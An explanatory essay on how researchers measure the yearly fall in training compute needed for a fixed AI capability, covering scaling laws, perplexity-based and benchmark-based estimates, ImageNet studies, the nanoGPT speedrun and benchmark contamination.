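# Choosing what to hold fixed when measuring how fast AI training gets cheaper

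## What "the same capability for less" means

Developers can train an AI model of a given ability with less computation each year, because they find better model designs, training methods and data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, or software progress, and usually express it as the factor by which the computation needed for the same capability falls each year. They disagree on the factor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a panel of experts, projects a gain of 2 to 6 times a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60 times. In a newsletter post, Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, gathered the published estimates for language models and found that their error bars together run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year.

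Limited data and questionable statistical assumptions explain some of that spread. But the studies also define "the same capability" differently, and that choice can change the estimated rate substantially.

The rate of efficiency progress matters to regulators because some proposals for governing AI apply only to training runs above a set amount of computation. *The Closing Window* points out that such a threshold has to come down as training gets more efficient, until a dangerous model might fit on a single consumer graphics chip. Forecasters need to know the rate too. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated whether AI systems doing AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, while knowing all the other inputs together would resolve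 only 24%.

### Compute, loss and the scaling curve

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that go into training a model. For a language model it follows from two counts: the parameters N, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the tokens D, the words and pieces of words that the model reads during training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out the arithmetic. Running one token through the model takes about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many again. That makes 6N per token, so

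C ≈ 6ND.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for a total of about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute.

Training lowers the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every token that might follow. The loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, and the model's loss L is the average over the text. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power L. A loss of 3 is a perplexity of about 20, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

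Loss is precise and easy to measure, but hardly anyone uses a model for its loss. To measure abilities closer to what people want, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. One of the best known, MMLU, has multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law.

A recipe is a model design, a training procedure and a source of data. Using one recipe to train a series of models with more and more compute, then plotting their performance against compute, gives the recipe's scaling curve. Kaplan and colleagues found that when they sized each model well for its compute, C, loss fell as a power law, in proportion to C raised to the power −0.05. This curve is very flat: ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. A small difference in performance therefore corresponds to a large difference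 in compute. A new recipe that lowers the loss by only 5% gives the same improvement as using 2.8 times the compute with the old one.

DeepMind's Chinchilla is an example of a better recipe. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models of different sizes and concluded that developers were making their models too big and training them on too little text. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute budget, about 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, they trained Chinchilla, a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher.

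One can describe that improvement in two ways. Chinchilla did better than Gopher with the same compute, so the curve moved up at that budget. A developer using the new rule could also have matched Gopher with less compute, so the curve moved left. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calculates that, at the scale of the largest models of the time, the leftward shift meant two to four times less compute for the same loss. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls the leftward shift the access effect, because more people can afford a given performance, and the upward shift the performance effect, because everyone gets better performance for a given budget.

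"The same capability for less" is the leftward shift of the curve. Multiplying a model's actual training compute by the factor of this shift gives its "effective compute", the amount the old recipe would have needed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that the factor depends strongly on the scale of training, rather than being the same along the whole curve as in the simple picture.

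### From a yearly factor to a halving time

If the compute needed for a capability falls r-fold a year, then after t years it stands at 1/rᵗ of where it began. Setting that fraction to one half and solving for t gives the halving time in months:

halving time = 12 × ln 2 / ln r.

A threefold fall each year means halving every 7.6 months, close to the rate Ho and colleagues found for language models from 2012 to 2023, which was a halving about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14). A tenfold fall, the best guess in the Epoch AI post (80% interval 2 to 50 times), means halving every 3.6 months. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) analysis of models from 2023 to 2025, gives a 57-fold fall, or a halving every 2.1 months. That rate is a weighted average across several capability levels. The median across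 the same levels is a 16-fold fall, or a halving every 2.9 months.

Halving times make these rates look closer than they are. Halving times of 7.6 and 2.1 months differ by less than a factor of four, but the reductions compound. After three years at the slowest of the three rates, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to reach today would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is still more than GPT-3 took. At the fastest rate, it would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, several thousand times less than GPT-3.

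All of this concerns operations. The dollar cost falls faster because hardware also gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, if the compute needed fell threefold in a year, the dollar cost would fall about 4.5-fold. Prices also reflect cloud providers' margins and how fully a developer uses its chips, so a study of methods and data has to count operations.

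### AlexNet's accuracy as a fixed target

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI brought a method into machine learning that holds performance fixed and tracks the fall in compute needed to reach it. They borrowed the idea from classical computer science, where people judge a sorting algorithm by how many steps it needs to sort a list. Machine-learning papers of the time mostly reported record scores and ignored how much compute they took.

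"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks, as its fixed level. The version of AlexNet that Hernandez and Brown trained reached 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, meaning that the right label was among the model's five best guesses for 79.1% of the pictures. They then trained later designs, mostly from public code with its suggested settings, and noted when each one first did as well as AlexNet. They calculated the compute for each design by multiplying the operations per image, the images per epoch (one pass through the training pictures), and the number of epochs it took to reach that level.

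By 2019 the best design, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, with 22 times fewer epochs and half the operations per epoch. GoogLeNet, an earlier record holder, needed 11 times fewer epochs but more than twice the operations per epoch, for a net 4.3-fold reduction in compute. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the compute needed halved every 16 months over the seven years, which is roughly a 1.7-fold fall each year. These figures cover only the final training run and exclude the experiments and searches that produced each design, a limitation that OpenAI's post on the study, *AI and efficiency*, acknowledges.

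"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" includes a quick check of whether the result depends on the accuracy level chosen. At a higher level, the 92.9% accuracy of a 2015 network called ResNet-50, the compute needed halved every 17 months. Changing the task made a much larger difference. In English-to-French translation, a Transformer (the design behind today's language models) surpassed a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, which means the compute needed halved about every 6 months.

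ImageNet accuracy was an easy target to hold fixed because the models were trained to classify those images. Pilz and colleagues distinguish ImageNet, which measures performance on the trained task directly, from benchmarks such as MMLU, which mostly measure how useful a model is for something else. It also helped that the test gave a single number the field had cared about for years, and that the networks were small enough for two researchers to retrain.

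A general language model has no such target. It is trained to predict the next token, but people use it to write code, answer legal questions, translate text and do many other things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the abilities of such systems "jagged", strong on some tasks and weak on others that look no harder, and notes that this makes them difficult to assess with any single metric. If a small new model matches a large old one at mathematics but is worse at Swahili, whether it has "the same capability" depends on which tasks matter to the person comparing them.

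### Catching up and moving the frontier

The 44-fold figure measures catch-up progress, which is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model has already reached. In this case, later researchers matched AlexNet's performance with less training compute. Catch-up progress can be observed from each model's release date, score and training compute. Training compute is often an outside estimate because many developers do not publish it, but it is an estimate of compute that was actually used.

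Frontier progress is the rise in the best attainable capability that comes from better methods and data, with compute held fixed. To measure it directly, someone would have to train a model with an old recipe and a modern budget, then see how far it falls short of the modern model. Hernandez and Brown described such an experiment, which would scale up the models of 2012 with more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". A developer has little reason to run it at full size, since it would cost as much as a leading model and produce an obsolete one.

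The missing experiment matters most when a capability is new. AlexNet reached an accuracy that no earlier system had reached, and no one knows how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match it. Hernandez and Brown guessed that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, to AlphaGo's level at Go could easily have taken 1,000 times the compute or more. A measurement that starts from the first model to succeed leaves out such gains, so they thought the 44-fold figure might strongly understate the progress in image classification.

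Researchers instead infer frontier progress from a fitted curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, combines many benchmarks into one capability scale and uses families of models built by the same recipe to estimate how much capability rises with extra compute. Its central result is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, or equivalently that capability rises by about 0.3 units a year with compute held fixed. Both figures depend heavily on which of three model families supplies the curve's slope. The yearly fall in compute ranges from none to 50-fold, and the yearly gain in capability from 0.1 to 0.5 units.

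The two kinds of progress can differ a great deal over the same years. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Its regression attributes 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, which grew about 5,000-fold among the top models, and so leaves a modest part for better methods. Over the same period, the compute needed to reach a low score, 15% after correcting for lucky guesses, fell 50-fold among the major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included. These falls can be read off a list of models, whereas the 80 to 90% figure depends on the regression being right.

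Developers catching up to the frontier can also use distillation, in which they train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation requires a stronger model to exist already, so, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, it cannot directly advance the state of the art, though it can spread existing abilities quickly and cheaply.

### What a measurer has to decide

Anyone measuring a catch-up rate for language models must first choose which quantity to hold fixed. It could be the loss on some body of text, the score on one benchmark, an index built from many benchmarks, or usefulness in real work. The halving time in the English-French result is well under half the one for images, so a rate for one quantity may not apply to another.

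The measured gain also depends on how high the threshold is set. Hernandez and Brown noted that AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs. If its makers had stopped there, three tenths of a point lower, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* makes the more general criticism that an easy threshold makes better algorithms look unimportant, because early models can reach it with a little more compute, while a hard threshold attributes nearly all the progress to them.

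Training and test conditions also need to be held fixed. When Hernandez and Brown smoothed the learning-rate schedule, their measured efficiency often rose by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. For language models, test scores also vary with the wording of the prompt, and many recent models do better when they can use more computation to reason before answering. A small model that reasons at length may match a large one that answers immediately, but comparing only their training compute would leave out the extra computation the small model uses to answer.

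Finally, anyone measuring this needs a way to check that two models with the same score are equally capable. This matters less for AlexNet and EfficientNet, because the score captured nearly everything people wanted from them. But a language model's training data may have included the test questions, or its developer may have tuned it for that kind of test. It can then match an older model on the benchmark and still be worse at the work the benchmark is meant to represent.

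## Holding prediction error fixed

Developers train language models to predict the next token, so the closest counterpart to AlexNet's accuracy is a model's loss, or equivalently its perplexity, on a fixed text outside its training data.

Loss is continuous, so it can distinguish between two weak models that may both do no better than chance on a multiple-choice test. It also allows comparisons over a long period, because researchers reported perplexity on the same few texts for more than a decade, from the recurrent networks of 2012 to the transformers of 2023. Most benchmarks, as Epoch AI notes, saturate too quickly to show long-run trends. Loss is much harder to saturate because it can keep falling until only the unpredictability of the text itself remains, and no one knows exactly how low that is.

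### The text, the tokenizer and the context

Two loss figures are comparable only if the models predicted the same text under the same conditions, including the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models give a passage exactly the same probability, and the loss summed over the whole passage is 3,900. If the first model's tokenizer cuts the passage into 1,300 tokens, its loss per token is 3.0 and its perplexity is 20. If the second model's tokenizer cuts it into 1,500, its loss per token is 2.6 and its perplexity is 13.5. The second model looks much better, although both predict the passage equally well. Scaling curves are so flat that, on the one Kaplan and colleagues found, a drop in loss from 3.0 to 2.6 would look like a 17-fold reduction in compute.

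A model also predicts the next word better when it has a longer context, meaning that it can use more of the preceding text. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts may have been 10 to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. Whether to correct for this is debatable, because researchers had to invent new methods to make long contexts practical. Fixing a short context leaves those inventions out of the measurement, while letting the context grow combines their effect with that of everything else.

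The result also depends on smaller details of testing, such as how the tester cleans the text and how far the context window moves between predictions. Papers often omit these details.

### Reading a halving time off a scaling law

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, the main study of this kind, Ho and colleagues gathered perplexities from around 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. The test text came from WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles and share a test set, and from the older Penn Treebank. Of more than 400 models, 231 had the perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training set size that the analysis needed. To keep a few papers with many similar models from dominating, they used at most three models from each paper, which removed about 50 of the 231.

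They started with the scaling law from the Chinchilla work,

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ.

E is the loss that no model can avoid. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The exponents α and β set how quickly those terms shrink as N and D grow.

Ho and colleagues then added time. They assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token count for more, at a steady exponential rate. After t years, N parameters do the work of N × exp(at) older ones, and D tokens do the work of D × exp(bt). Putting these "effective" quantities into the law gives

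L = E + A/(N × exp(at))ᵅ + B/(D × exp(bt))ᵝ.

To reach the same loss t years later, a developer needs only N × exp(−at) parameters and D × exp(−bt) tokens. Compute is about 6ND, so the amount needed falls by a factor of exp(a + b) each year, which gives

halving time in years = ln 2 / (a + b).

The fit gives a and b indirectly. It estimates α at 0.068 and α × a, the yearly improvement in the parameter term, at 0.004, so a is about 0.06. For data, it estimates β at 0.040 and β × b at 0.036, so b is 0.90. Together, a and b sum to 0.96, and ln 2 divided by 0.96 is 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues' central figure, the median over many refits to resampled data, is 8.4 months.

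The estimates are too uncertain to show how much of the progress came from using data better and how much from using parameters better. Neither yearly improvement is statistically distinguishable from zero by itself, and in the refits one tends to rise when the other falls, so only their combined effect is reasonably stable. The main fit credits nearly all the progress to data, but according to Epoch AI, small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shift most of it to parameters.

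Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula, including this one, by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. The version they chose gives each test text its own A and B and drops E, which they could not estimate reliably from the data. It accounts for about 91% of the variation in the left-out results. That is a good fit, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from methods and how much from scale, because newer models had both better methods and far more compute, and several different formulas predicted the losses almost equally well.

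Every formula must also assume something about scale. The chosen formula gives small and huge models the same percentage saving each year, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* disputes. Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold gain, but Ho and colleagues point out that they observed no gain even half that large in their data.

As a cross-check without the formula, they looked for models with about the same loss as a known one and tracked how the compute fell. It halved every 5.9 months at GPT-2's loss, 6.9 months at Gopher's and 14.9 months at that of Megatron-LM, another large early transformer. Each figure is rough because few models come close to any of these losses.

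### Why the published intervals differ

The 8-month figure has appeared with different error ranges in the first version of the paper in March 2024, in the revised version at the NeurIPS conference that December, and in a recalculation Epoch AI published later.

| Estimate | Halving time (months) | Interval (months) |
|---|---|---|
| First version, chosen formula | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 (95%) |
| First version, ten best formulas pooled | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 (95%) |
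| Conference version, chosen formula | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 (90%) |
| Conference version, formulas pooled | 7.5 | 1.7 to 22.5 (90% in the abstract, 95% in the text) |
| Later recalculation on updated data | about 8 | about 2 to 20 (95%) |

The narrower intervals are calculated as if the chosen formula were right, so they reflect only the uncertainty from having a limited set of models. Pooling adds the disagreement between formulas, which makes the range much wider. The familiar "5 to 14 months" is the interval for one formula, so it leaves out much of the uncertainty. The "2 to 22 months" in the conference abstract is a fairer summary, although Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the very fast rates at its lower end. In the last row, Epoch AI's interval is a fall of 1.5 to 64 times a year, with the central estimate unchanged at about threefold.

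The researcher Parker Whitfill found a bug in the study's code, but Epoch AI reports that it did not change the numbers much. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) raises the potentially more damaging objection that the formula treats all models published on the same date as if their developers had equally good methods. In reality some developers have better methods than others, and developers choose how much data to use knowing how good their methods are.

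A developer with excellent methods may beat its rivals without collecting a huge training set, so its model will have a low loss despite modest data. A regression that doesn't account for the better methods will underestimate how much data matters and set β too low. The rate of progress in using data is the yearly improvement divided by β, so underestimating β makes progress look too fast. Experiments that hold methods fixed give a β of about 0.37, while the estimate from historical models is 0.04. If this selection effect explained the whole gap, the true growth rate would be about nine times slower, and the halving time would be around six years instead of 8 months.

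Whitfill presents the ninefold figure as a first pass, because the two estimates could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the range of compute in their data, where the competing scaling laws have similar slopes. The regression could also understate progress, if the companies with the most data have the best methods. In Whitfill's simulations, where true progress was 45% a year, the regression estimated 93% when better methods went with less data and 16.5% when they went with more, with a correlation of magnitude 0.5 in each case. The size of those errors depends on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

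A halving time of six years seems too long. The direct comparisons at the levels of GPT-2 and Gopher do not use β, and they give halving times of six to seven months. They have their own selection problems, since developers who publish a small model with a low loss tend to be the efficient ones, but only a very large bias could make six years look like six months. Still, Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in the Epoch AI post. Ho and Whitfill had already argued that experiments are the best way to get better evidence, in a joint piece listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page.

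### What perplexity leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of this rate would cover only part of what makes today's models useful. Ho and colleagues studied pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers then post-train the model. Instruction tuning uses examples to teach it to answer a request, where a purely pre-trained model might just continue the text. Reasoning training gives it problems with checkable answers and reinforces the chains of reasoning that lead to correct answers.

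Neither stage is meant to make the model better at predicting Wikipedia text. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on GPQA and MATH, two benchmarks of science and mathematics questions. Measurements of perplexity would not show that gain.

Better training data is a less clear-cut case, because some of its benefit does lower perplexity. Ho and colleagues' method counts that part but cannot separate it from better use of the same data. A model predicts a fixed test text better when its training data resembles that text. Adding encyclopedia articles to the training set will lower a model's loss on WikiText, even if it does little for the model's ability to write software. Replacing ordinary web pages with worked mathematical solutions may make the model much better at mathematics but leave its loss on WikiText unchanged or slightly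 higher. Wikipedia is also a common source of training text, so a later model may have been trained on the test articles themselves.

This omission has probably grown over time. Epoch AI argues that much, perhaps most, of the recent progress came from data, as developers moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. A halving time based on WikiText would miss most of the benefit of that shift, so for models of the past few years it probably understates how quickly useful abilities have become cheaper to train.

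### When equal loss means equal ability

Loss is an imperfect stand-in for ability because two models with the same loss can perform differently on real tasks. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, a 2022 paper by Hong Liu and colleagues at Stanford, showed this using simplified datasets on which a model could reach the lowest possible loss. Three changes left the loss at that minimum but altered how well the model did once adapted to other tasks: training for longer, using a larger model and switching to a different training algorithm.

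Those conditions were artificial, since large language models rarely get close to the lowest possible loss on real text. In *LLMs on the Line* (2025), Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied conditions closer to practice, comparing many language models' loss on one text with their loss on other texts and tasks. Models trained on the same data fell along nearly the same curve. Changing their size, optimization settings, or architecture (from transformer to Mamba) made little difference. Changing the pre-training data moved the models onto a different curve, so the same loss on the first text corresponded to different performance on the tasks.

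If that result holds generally, loss is a reasonable thing to hold fixed when comparing two architectures or optimizers on the same training data, because a model that reaches a given loss with less compute will usually need less compute to reach the same task performance too. Loss is a poor choice for comparing recipes with different data. Historical studies have to compare such recipes because their models come from hundreds of teams that each chose their own training text.

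### The nanoGPT speedrun

An ongoing public contest avoids this problem by fixing the data. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published code that reproduced the smallest version of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) in the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model reached a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of filtered web pages. Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, started the contest to reach the same loss on the same type of machine in the least time.

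The rules hold constant much of what varies in the historical data. Contestants may not change the stream of training tokens or the test text, which also rules out a new tokenizer. One contestant reached the target in 2.77 minutes, faster than any official record at the time, with a tokenizer that needed only about half the vocabulary. Jordan listed the run as notable but did not count it as a record, and observed that it made no better use of the data. Loss also varies by chance from run to run, so contestants must submit enough runs to show that their average loss is at or below 3.28 at a significance level of 0.01. Anyone can rerun the code and time it, whereas historical studies usually estimate compute from a paper's description.

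Context length is the main exception, because the rules allow any length as long as the model still assigns valid probabilities to the text. In November 2024 one contestant extended the context from 1,024 to about 64,000 tokens, using a new software tool for attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to earlier ones. This change cut the record from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes.

By January 2025 the record was down to about 3 minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that it stayed there until July, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. By May 2026 it was 81.2 seconds. Many of the improvements were tiny. For example, *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes how three students tried dozens of ideas that failed before finding one that saved 0.6 seconds. On 28 October 2026, Brunborg cut the record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds. The method, described in *N-gram hinted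 language modeling* (2026), gives the model hints retrieved from n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens.

The record fell from 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds in 29 months, a 400-fold reduction, or a halving every 3.4 months. If the record still stood at 39.9 seconds, the halving time would be 4.8 months. A single submission made that difference, so even a well-controlled measurement can give an unstable trend.

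This is also not a halving time for training compute in the sense used so far, because the contest is scored in seconds. Some records came from keeping the chips busier, using less precise arithmetic or installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software that runs the training, none of which necessarily reduces the number of operations. The first stretch did include a large gain in how efficiently models learned from data. As the time fell 15-fold, to 3 minutes, the number of training tokens fell almost as much, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion. A separate track comes closer to isolating progress in optimizers. Entrants compete to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps and can change little besides the optimizer and its settings, according to Prime Intellect, a company that entered AI agents in the track in 2026.

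The outdated baseline also exaggerates the trend, because much of the early progress came from updating it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the 77 records up to March 2026, which together made training 31 times faster. Techniques taken directly from existing papers or software accounted for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work for 3.0 and ideas that originated in the contest for 1.6. Without the directly imported techniques, the gain is almost fivefold over 22 months, which is equivalent to halving training time about every 10 months.

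METR cites two analyses of GPT-2 training since 2019, both with an efficiency gain of about 1.6 to 1.7 times a year when counting only operations. At that rate, the number of operations needed halves every 16 to 18 months, about half as fast as in Ho and colleagues' central estimate. The difference may be partly due to scale, since GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and some of the most important improvements help large models more.

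Conversely, some tricks that help a tiny model may help a large one little. N-gram hints could be an example, because a large model has room to learn common sequences for itself. But Muon, an optimizer that contestants developed for the speedrun, has since been used to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Jordan concedes that no one can fully refute the charge that the contest's methods will fail at scale, but ran one test. Jordan trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using the October 2024 recipe, which was about 3.5 times faster than the original at the small size. The model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. Training it cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version, a 2.5-fold saving. Most of the gain therefore carried over to a model twelve times larger and to a test that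 no one had optimized for.

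## Holding one benchmark score fixed

When checking the speedrun recipe on HellaSwag, Jordan held a test score fixed instead of a loss. Test scores can reflect gains from post-training and well-chosen data that perplexity misses. But developers can prepare a model for a test, and the score depends on how the tester runs the test.

To measure a halving time this way, an analyst picks a benchmark and a threshold, such as 60% on MMLU, and lists the models that reach it with their release dates and training compute. The analyst keeps only the models that used less compute than every earlier model on the list, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. If the line falls by half an order of magnitude a year, for example, the compute needed to reach the threshold falls 3.2-fold a year, or halves every 7.2 months.

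Epoch AI calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. Few models land exactly on a chosen score, so analysts usually accept a narrow range. Even then, they often have only a handful of models to fit a line to, and two released close together can give an absurd slope. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall 240-million-fold in a year. The gap probably reflects differences between the two companies more than a month of progress.

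Errors in the compute estimates do not cancel out either. Because the analyst keeps only the models with the lowest compute estimates, a model whose compute is underestimated is likely to end up on the line, while one whose compute is overestimated usually drops out.

### Thresholds near the ends of the curve

Test scores follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows. Small models can only guess, so they score about 25% on a test with four choices per question. With more compute, the score rises steeply, then levels off as the model gets nearly everything right except ambiguous questions and those with mistakes in the answer key.

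Suppose the score rises from 25% towards 95% along a logistic curve, gaining about 26 points per tenfold increase in compute at its steepest. Going from 60% to 61%, in the middle of the curve, takes 9% more compute. Going from 26% to 27%, or from 93% to 94%, requires tripling the compute. Chance can easily move the score on a 1,000-question test by a point, so a threshold near either end can make the measured rate at which training gets cheaper very unreliable.

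The compute at which models first do better than guessing can also change. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) estimates this point on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP for models from before November 2023. After those models received some extra training on 64,000 practice questions, the estimate fell to 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 23 times lower. If the fixed score were just above chance, this extra training would look like a 23-fold gain in efficiency.

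### ImageNet accuracy

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, avoided having to choose a threshold by fitting the whole S-curve. They extended an existing collection of 124 image classifiers tested on ImageNet and used at most three models from each paper. Their measure was top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the model's first guess is right. Leaving out random noise, their formula is

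accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

C represents how much useful computation went into the model, and D represents how much useful data. The fit gives

C = 0.889 + 0.159t + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019t + 0.063 × ln(data).

Here t is the number of years since 2012, and compute and data are multiples of what AlexNet used. Each year of progress adds 0.159 to C, while doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. Better methods therefore have the same effect as doubling the compute every 0.107/0.159 = 0.67 years, or about 8 months. The published figure is 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months, and is an average over refits to resampled data.

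The yearly gain in D is too small to distinguish from zero, so nearly all the measured progress in image classification came from using compute better. Ho and colleagues, in their main fit for language models, instead attributed nearly all of the progress to data.

Hernandez and Brown had found a halving time of 16 months on the same set of pictures. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute part of the difference to Hernandez and Brown's use of AlexNet's accuracy, which is an easy threshold. They suggest that another part arises because Hernandez and Brown retrained old networks with modern software, so their figures leave out improvements in that software. This second explanation is a reason for caution about the 9 months. Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and faster software shortens training without reducing their number. But when a paper gave only training time, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated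 the operations from the hours, often assuming that the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed, so faster software could look like fewer operations.

They also calculated how the halving time depends on the threshold:

| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

The choice of threshold makes little difference between 60% and 80%, but at 88% the compute needed appears to fall about 250,000-fold a year. This can happen because the formula limits accuracy to σ(D), however much compute is used. With AlexNet's data and the methods of 2012, D is 1.783 and σ(D) is 0.86, so accuracy could not exceed 86%. Once more data or better methods make 88% possible, the calculated saving relative to 2012 is infinite.

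### GPT-3's compute, five years later

For language models, Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download. The two models took about the same compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU.

According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a small part of the network. Only these active parameters count towards N in the formula C ≈ 6ND, so training such a model with GPT-3's 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP would take about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 50 times as many as were used to train GPT-3.

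Because the two models used equal compute, Epoch AI had to estimate how much compute the older approach would have needed to reach the new score. It did this using the relation between compute and MMLU score among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models. Spread over the years between the two models, the compute needed fell 2- to 5-fold a year, halving every 5 to 12 months. Over five years, those rates compound to a reduction of between 32-fold and about 3,000-fold, so the total is uncertain by a factor of about 100.

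Two other differences between the models probably make the rate look faster. OpenAI trained GPT-3 before MMLU came out and released gpt-oss-20b five years after, so only the newer model's developers could have prepared for the benchmark. The newer model also uses extra computation to reason before it answers.

### GPT-2's score for $73

Karpathy, whose code was the starting point for the speedrun, also maintains nanochat, a project for training a small chat model cheaply from scratch. Its target is GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, a metric that combines 22 tests. According to Karpathy's figures, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours. At $8 an hour for each chip, that cost about $43,000. By January 2026, nanochat could beat the score in 3.04 hours on a machine with eight H100 chips, for about $73. Many of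 nanochat's improvements came from the speedrun.

This is a 590-fold reduction, or 9.2 halvings in seven years. The cost therefore halved about every 9 months, a 2.5-fold fall each year.

This halving time is in dollars, so part of it comes from cheaper hardware. If chip performance per dollar had grown 49% a year for all seven years, the rate Epoch AI reports for the period since 2023, it would have risen about 16-fold. That accounts for 4 of the 9.2 halvings and leaves a 36-fold reduction from everything else, which is 1.7-fold a year, or a halving every 16 months. If hardware had improved by only 30% a year, it would account for about a 6-fold reduction, and everything else would have halved the cost every 13 months. The 16-month figure is close to the 16 to 18 months found by the two analyses METR cites, which counted operations.

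After the effect of hardware prices is removed, the remaining savings still include gains from keeping the chips busier and from better training data. GPT-2's training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat's came from pages selected for their educational content. In March 2026 a contributor cut the training time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours by switching to another dataset. Some of the tests in CORE are school-style exams, so educational text may improve the score more than it improves the model for other uses.

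### Leaked questions and practice for the test

*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) distinguishes contamination, where the test questions are in the training data, from heavy training on the same kind of task without the actual questions. Both tend to make the measured trend faster. Questions can leak and developers can train for a test only after it exists, so later models benefit more and can pass the threshold with less compute.

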